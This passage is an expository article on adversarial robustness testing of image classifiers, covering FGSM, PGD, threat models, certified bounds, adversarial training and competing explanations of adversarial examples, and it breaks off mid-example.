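# Adversarial robustness testing beyond the fast gradient sign method

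## What a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A tester takes images with known labels, runs an attack (an algorithm that searches for a small, harmful alteration) on each one, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. That count depends on the attack as well as the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs very little computation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Many researchers tested their defences with FGSM, but models that passed often failed against attacks that searched more thoroughly.

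### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers x and returns a score for each class; its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel values. Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual version, contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

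The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the model's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is a list of 3,072 slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes both gradients.

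In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used such gradients to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network mislabel it, and they reliably found such changes. An input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong is now called an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that, on ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including those with a different design or different training images. Even simple linear classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples.

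The search was slow because Szegedy and colleagues solved a new optimisation problem for every image, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that refines its answer over many gradient evaluations. This was fast enough for a demonstration, but too slow for generating adversarial examples throughout training to teach the network to resist them.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure is meaningless without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what result would refute the defender's claim. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying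 a malicious program as harmless.

A test usually defines the attacker's capabilities by limiting the size of the change to the input. The most studied limit, the max norm, lets the attacker change every input feature by at most a perturbation budget ε. If δ_j is the change to feature j, then |δ_j| ≤ ε for every j. The images that satisfy this limit form the max-norm ball around the original image, which is geometrically a cube.

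Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The customary budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models. These budgets are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under much larger changes, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the full range in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

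Real attackers do not have to stay within a max-norm limit. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit is a poor match for real threats, but defend it because it is precise enough to test against and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules. A model that passes under the limit may still fail under those rules.

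The remaining part is what the attacker knows. A white-box attack has access to the model's parameters and so to its gradients, while a black-box attack can at most query the model and see its scores or only its chosen label. Transfer attacks are black-box attacks that exploit Szegedy's finding that adversarial examples carry over between networks. The attacker builds the examples on their own model and uses them on the target. For evaluating a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. An attacker with the parameters can do anything an outsider can, so robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

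### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For n test images x_i with labels y_i and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i such that f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every allowed δ.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies every point in the ball correctly, so a single misclassified point disqualifies it. Random sampling is poor at finding such points. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

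Testers can't check every point in the ball. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10^3,780 possible images in one ball. More efficient exact methods are also limited, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. So testers run an attack, which tests a small part of the ball, perhaps a few dozen or a few thousand points, and returns one altered image.

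Suppose the model is right everywhere in the ball around some image. Then it is right on whatever point the attack hands back. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy therefore also counts towards accuracy under the attack, and it follows that

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack.

Accuracy under attack equals true robust accuracy only if the attack succeeds on every image where success is possible. A success proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. A failure may mean either that the ball contains no adversarial example or that the search missed one, and the attack's score is the same in both cases.

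Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss. They define the true adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the highest loss anywhere in the ball, and the measured risk as the average loss at the points a given attack finds. The true risk minus the measured risk, which they call the model's obscurity to that attack, can never be negative. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, so a larger test set brings it closer to the truth. The error from a weak attack is always biased towards making the model look safer, and a larger test set makes the measurement more precise without removing that bias.

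Uesato and colleagues found that stronger attacks sometimes removed nearly all of a model's measured robustness, even though the model itself had not changed. One ImageNet defence, which used a denoising network to clean each image before classification, scored 75% in the kind of evaluation its designers had used and 0% under the stronger attacks, at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that also cleans its inputs, fell from 75% to below 10%.

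The choice of attack can change the measured accuracy substantially, even for a defence that held up. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, then tested it against several attacks at 8/255. It scored as high as 86.0% against examples transferred from a copy of the network with ordinary training. White-box FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one, reduced it to 45.8% with twenty steps. All three results are valid upper bounds on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack at 8/255. Only the lowest is of much use, and the true value may be lower still.

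Simple reasoning can sometimes show that a reported accuracy is impossible. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.7 of the pixel range. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

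*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. So for at least 24.72% of the test images, the model misclassifies either the original or some altered version within that budget. The test cannot determine whether the true share is 25% or 35%, but a large gap between the measured and true shares is less likely than with FGSM, because AutoAttack searches far more thoroughly.

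### Proofs give a lower bound

A verifier tries to prove that the ball contains no misclassified points, whereas an attack searches for one. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds, is a lower bound on robust accuracy because an image may be safe even when the verifier fails to prove it.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such method. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, for instance 112 to 128, and computes the resulting range for each unit of the network, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

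The ranges are safe but often far too wide. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them separately and gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates through the layers until the final ranges overlap and the proof fails. Other methods give up some certainty to apply more widely. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes one of these, randomised smoothing, as giving certificates that hold only with a stated probability and for a smoothed version of the classifier.

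Suppose a model correctly classifies all 100 unperturbed images in a test set. A weak attack fools it on 30 of them, so robust accuracy is at most 70%. A strong attack fools it on 80, including those 30, which lowers the upper bound to 20%. A verifier proves 10 images safe, which sets a lower bound of 10%. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 10% and 20%, and the gap comes from the 10 images that neither attack fooled the model on and the verifier did not prove safe. The weak attack's 70% is a valid upper bound, but it would be wrong to report it as the model's robustness. If the weak attack had also fooled the model on one image that the strong attack missed, the upper bound would be 19%, because an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

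In practice, the gap between the two bounds can be very small or very large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easy to verify. At 8/255, they certified 35.84% of the images, and the network scored 36.69% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. Another network of the same design, which they trained on adversarial examples and not for verification, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 41.99%. However, their verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its 1,000-second time limit, and they put the network's certified accuracy at roughly zero.

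The second network's certified bound of zero mostly reflects how hard the network is to analyse and does not show that it is fragile. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds off their leaderboard because, on networks not trained for certification, the bounds tend to fall far below the true robust accuracy, while good attacks usually come much closer. A proof also guarantees nothing about images it does not cover. Still, unlike the first network's 35.84%, the second network's lead depends on the strength of the attack.

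### Training against an attack

The main way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against its current state. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested optimisation problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change to an input that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. The defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training data. If training could drive the whole expression close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed on more than a tiny share of inputs from the same source.

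Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so training uses an attack to approximate the solution. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs the attack against the current weights, replaces the images with the altered versions, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, which adds seven gradient computations to every update. A one-step attack such as FGSM is attractive for training because it adds only one.

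The loss at the point an attack finds is at most the true maximum over the ball, so adversarial training pushes down a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training, as Melis and colleagues explain, pushes down an upper bound instead, which usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. Lowering the upper bound limits how large the worst-case loss can be, but lowering the lower bound does not. The network can also reach a low training loss by becoming harder for that particular attack to search, while the adversarial examples remain. In gradient masking, for example, the network's gradients point the attack in useless directions.

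## The fast gradient sign method and the argument from linearity

Adversarial examples were puzzling because the networks that failed on them did so well on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas early guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which might make a deep network's output change erratically between similar images. When a linear function has many inputs, changing each one slightly can change the output a lot. FGSM follows from the linearity argument with one line of algebra.

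### Many small changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each input x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results. Its output, called the activation, is w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n. If an attacker adds δ to the input x, the activation changes by w·δ.

Under a max-norm limit the attacker can choose each δ_j separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Input j contributes most when δ_j is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, and the contribution is then ε|w_j|. The best perturbation is therefore

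δ = ε · sign(w),

and it shifts the activation by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|). Mathematicians write the sum in brackets as ‖w‖₁. If m is the average size of a weight, the shift equals ε·m·n.

The budget ε caps the change to each input, but the shift in the activation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and every weight of size 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5. If the activation is the log-odds of a class, a shift of that size can lower the class's probability from 99% to below 1%.

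Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by 0.007. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε·m·√n = 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.027. The attacker's perturbation changes each value by the same amount but produces a shift √n ≈ 388 times as large. A classifier can therefore classify noisy camera images well and still be easy to attack.

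Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are far stronger. They explain that this response is a mistake because an 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel.

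### From one unit to a network

Designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes positive values through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but networks built from them usually work best when most units stay in the nearly linear middle range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that a perturbation designed for a linear function should also harm a deep network.

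To build one, they replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation around the original input. Writing g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·g.

The only part that the attacker controls is δ·g. This is the linear unit's problem again, with g in place of w, so it has the same solution:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

This is FGSM. The attacker runs the network once, backpropagates once to get g, and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. If three pixel values have slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.001 and ε is 8/255, they move by +8, −8 and +8 levels. The sizes of the slopes don't matter because the max norm limits only the largest change, so moving one value by ε leaves just as much room to move the others. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t can instead lower the loss for that label, using x − ε · sign(∇_x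 L(θ, x, t)). The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes this version.

The method had three purposes. It was meant to produce adversarial examples faster than the L-BFGS search of 2013. Its success would also count as evidence for the linear explanation, since a crude linear step should fail against a highly nonlinear function. Finally, it made adversarial training practical, because a network could get fresh adversarial examples at every update. The attack can serve all three purposes without finding the worst point in the ball.

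### Where one step is exact

For one kind of model FGSM does find the worst point. Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It gives class 1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cross-entropy loss for both labels is then

L = softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

Softplus always rises as z rises, so the attacker maximises the loss by maximising what is inside the brackets. With a perturbation δ this becomes −y(w·x + b) − y(w·δ). The first term is fixed. The second is largest at δ = −yε · sign(w), where it equals ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

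softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

FGSM arrives at the same δ. The gradient of the loss is −y·w multiplied by a positive number, so its sign is −y · sign(w). (The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well. That is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it would have the attack lower the loss.)

The model misclassifies an attacked input exactly when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds y(w·x + b), the margin by which it was right. No other perturbation within the budget reduces this margin more, so for logistic regression, accuracy under FGSM equals robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, so its robust accuracy at that ε was 1%.

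The formula also shows how adversarial training differs from L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. In the adversarial loss, ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the softplus. Once the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁, the softplus is close to zero and the penalty has little effect, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights. On a maxout network for MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but with a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer, training error stayed above 5%.

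The method is no longer exact with more than two classes, because a single δ usually can't align with every class's weights. It also isn't exact with a hidden layer, because the gradient may be different at x + δ than at x.

### The 2014 results

Most of the experiments used MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range. People can still read the digits after this change because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper. The CIFAR-10 test used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that value is not directly comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

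| Model | Data, ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
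| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. The picture looked the same to people, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

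Two rows of the table test alternatives to the linearity argument. The twelve-network ensemble failed slightly more often than the single maxout network, although averaging should have removed the effect if adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks. Even examples made against one member fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. The generative model also did worse than the maxout network, which counts against the idea that a model trained to capture what digits look like, and not only to separate them, would resist adversarial examples.

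The radial basis function (RBF) network is deliberately nonlinear. Each unit responds strongly only near a learned centre, and its response fades with distance in every direction. The network misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues count this as resistance, since such low confidence in effect marks the input as unfamiliar. The result fits the linear explanation, though FGSM is not exact for an RBF network and a more thorough attack might have done more damage. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and when the team tried to build deeper models with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist attack, the models failed to fit their training data.

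In a related experiment, the team fed random noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the inputs and softmax regression on 59.8%, but the RBF network never did. A linear function gives more extreme outputs the further its input lies from the training data, which would explain the difference.

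### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, minimising

0.5 · L(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y),

and recomputing g as the weights changed. For a maxout network on MNIST this cut the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network still made mistakes on attacked training images, so they enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training the larger network overfitted slightly and had 1.14% clean error. With it, five runs averaged 0.782%, level with the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

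Adversarial training reduced the network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Adversarial examples generated on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, while those generated on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the original. All these figures come from the same one-step method that produced the training examples, so the adversarially trained network's error rates are only lower bounds on its error against the best attack at ε = 0.25, and they may be loose.

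Adding random noise in training gave no such benefit. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had 86.2% error under FGSM. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%. This is consistent with the calculation for the linear unit. Random noise shifts the activation by about zero on average, so training rarely includes difficult examples.

### Why different networks make the same mistakes

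As part of the nonlinear explanation, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. Adversarial examples would then fill tiny pockets throughout image space, too rare to appear in a test set but close to every image.

Transfer between networks is hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because two networks with different designs and training data would have no reason to have pockets at the same points. If networks are roughly linear, adversarial examples depend on the direction of the change, and any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient will work if the step is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 further along its FGSM direction and recorded the maxout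 network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, so the adversarial examples formed a continuous region, at least along that line.

Different networks also often assign an adversarial example the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. To test this, they generated adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on softmax regression, which is linear, and on a shallow RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the RBF network was fooled less often. When both models were wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's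 answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

The 84.6% agreement rate is good support for the proposal. The 54.3% rate is harder for it to explain, because guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network must be partly linear, and note that it agrees with softmax regression about as often (53.6%). Another possibility is that the perturbations contain something about the digits themselves that any trained model would pick up. This idea later became the basis of a rival explanation.

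### How much high dimension explains

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the sharpest criticism of the linear argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They agree that the shift w·δ grows in proportion to n, but point out that the activation w·x does too if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two, which determines whether the label changes, then stays constant.

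They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by 51. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of digits, the attack needed a perturbation of total length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

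They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Moving an image to the boundary therefore requires turning its right half grey, which would make it ambiguous to people too. This shows that linearity is not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to the 2014 paper's claim about high-dimensional problems.

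The original argument still holds for a linear unit that relies on many weakly informative inputs. Suppose that each of 150,528 inputs is shifted towards the correct class by an average of just 0.007 and otherwise varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A linear unit with weights of size 0.01 and the right signs has an average activation of 10.5 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so it is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.007 can reduce that average to zero, and accuracy falls to 50%. With only 1,000 such inputs, the unit would be right just 59% of the time even without an attacker, which is too low to be useful.

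The number of inputs therefore matters indirectly. With many inputs, a classifier can be accurate by adding up evidence so weak that a tiny change to each input can reverse it. In Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, each pixel carries as much evidence as before, so the attacker needs the same change per pixel. In their black and white images, each relevant pixel carries a great deal of evidence, so no small change is enough.

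The dimensional argument holds for untrained networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one step along the gradient flips the output's sign with high probability. The step is about 1/√d times as long as the input, where d is the input dimension, so its relative size shrinks as d grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of result to a broader class of activation functions. Because random weights are unrelated to the input, the original activation grows only like √d, and the attacker's advantage grows with dimension. The theorems don't cover trained networks, whose weights are aligned with the data.

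### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A classifier's accuracy depends on where its decision boundary crosses the sheet, but hardly on the angle of the crossing, because almost no data lies off the sheet. If the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, every image is close to it, and a small step off the sheet changes the label.

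They give an example in which the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. They measure vulnerability by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. For SVMs trained on 3s and 7s, that angle was about 5% of a right angle under strong regularisation (pressure during training to keep the weights small) and 92% under weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at a level of regularisation between the two. The strongly tilted classifiers had faint, noise-like adversarial perturbations, much like GoogLeNet's. The perturbations for ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7.

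Regularisation helped only when it acted directly on pixel values. Whitening is a standard preprocessing step that rescales every direction in the data to equal variance. After whitening, a regularised SVM had 1.5% test error, but a perturbation of length around 10^(−18) was enough to change its classification.

A tilted boundary can be flat, and one gradient step easily crosses a flat boundary. Tilting therefore explains FGSM's success as well as linearity does, and it also explains why some linear classifiers are vulnerable and others are not. The explanation is less secure for deep networks, where Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that overfitting causes the tilt and admit that they don't know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

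### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the faint patterns adversarial examples exploit do help predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For an image x with label y, which is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and so predicts the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed each image to make y·f as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as readily as any others.

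Their main experiment trained networks on labels that look wrong. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a different target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. When the target classes were random, the new network scored 63.3%. In a harsher version, images from each class were always given the label of the next class, so a network that relied on what people see would be wrong nearly every time. The new network still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

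This is hard to reconcile with pockets or overfitting. A second network could not learn to recognise real dogs from perturbations that exploited only quirks of the first network. The result also suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, so an attack on those features works against all of them. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the most vulnerable to examples transferred from the original network.

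In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training data. They rebuilt the images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. When perturbations were limited to a total length of 0.25, this network classified 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the original images. Attacks with up to 2,500 gradient steps lowered the 48.2% figure by no more than two percentage points. Both networks were built from the same nearly linear parts, so linearity alone cannot explain the difference.

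Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They note that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some from which a second network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Researchers also dispute how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard of usefulness, under which a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from these features alone.

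### Concepts that share directions

More recent work studies the network's internal activations. Many researchers think a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of these activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more concepts than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates the others that overlap with it. Natural images activate few concepts at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many concepts in a combination that makes the interference add up.

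Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer produced more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They measured vulnerability mainly with a one-step attack, which could have understated it for some networks, but an analytically constructed attack from earlier work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the same trend. Their evidence for ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, was only indirect. Robust versions were easier to decompose into separate features, which suggests less overlap.

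The cleanest test of linearity comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks on a synthetic task in which the true class is always the one with the most total evidence, so they could check whether an attack had changed the correct answer. When the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the networks had adversarial examples. These matched the perturbation predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). Networks with one dimension per class were also linear, but 1,000 attempts at every perturbation budget tested produced no adversarial examples.

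Attacks also transferred more often between networks whose concepts overlapped in similar ways. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of concepts, 98% of attacks carried over from one to another, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

The link is weaker in realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlaps in the final layer predicted an attack's effect on the classes not directly involved. When the final representation was limited to two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In their account, which they present as a refinement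 of the linear one, linearity lets a gradient attack work and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

### FGSM as evidence for linearity

FGSM does far better than random noise on ordinary networks. This rules out the most extreme form of nonlinearity, in which the loss varies erratically over distances smaller than ε. If the loss varied that way, the gradient at the original image would be little help in predicting the loss a full step away, and FGSM would do hardly better than noise.

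However, FGSM only needs the loss to rise far enough along one line, which can happen even when the loss is curved. If the loss were linear across the whole ball, FGSM would find the worst point in it, and no other attack could do better. But PGD fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network more often than FGSM did with the same budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same objection to the linear theory and instead traces vulnerability to the high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network places in each class. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

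Gorton and Lewis found that FGSM's single step barely changed the average number of features activated in the last stage of ResNet18, while PGD increased it substantially. Clean images activated 126 features, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351.

The linear account is best read as explaining why one gradient is so often enough to find an adversarial example. Why such examples exist depends on the weak evidence in the data and on how the network stores it. A failed FGSM attack is good evidence of robustness only if the loss is close to linear over the whole perturbation ball, and training or a defence can change how linear it is.

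## Why one gradient step is a weak test

FGSM fools most ordinary networks on most images, so it can show that they are fragile, but it usually understates how fragile they are. It takes a single full-sized step, and the gradient may point in a different direction by the end of that step.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss. A Taylor series approximates a function near a point by adding successive correction terms, and the next term measures how the loss bends away from the line:

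L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian, H, is a square table of second derivatives. Its entry H_jk is the rate at which the slope with respect to pixel value j changes as pixel value k increases. For a linear function, every entry is zero.

FGSM perturbs the input by δ = ε·s, where ε is the perturbation budget and s is the list of signs of the gradient g. A linear approximation of the loss predicts a rise of ε‖g‖₁. The curvature term changes that prediction by ½ε²·sᵀHs, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so doubling the budget doubles the predicted rise but quadruples the error.

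FGSM is certain to find the worst point if every slope keeps its sign throughout the ball, because moving any pixel value in FGSM's direction then raises the loss, whatever the other pixels do. Under the approximation above, slope j at the point x + δ is g_j plus the sum of H_jk·δ_k over all k. Changes within the budget can shift it by at most ε times the sum of |H_jk| over all k, so it keeps its sign if |g_j| is larger than that. An image has thousands of pixel values, and some of their slopes are usually close enough to zero to reverse after a tiny move.

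Suppose the input is a single number, the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss, measured from its starting value, is
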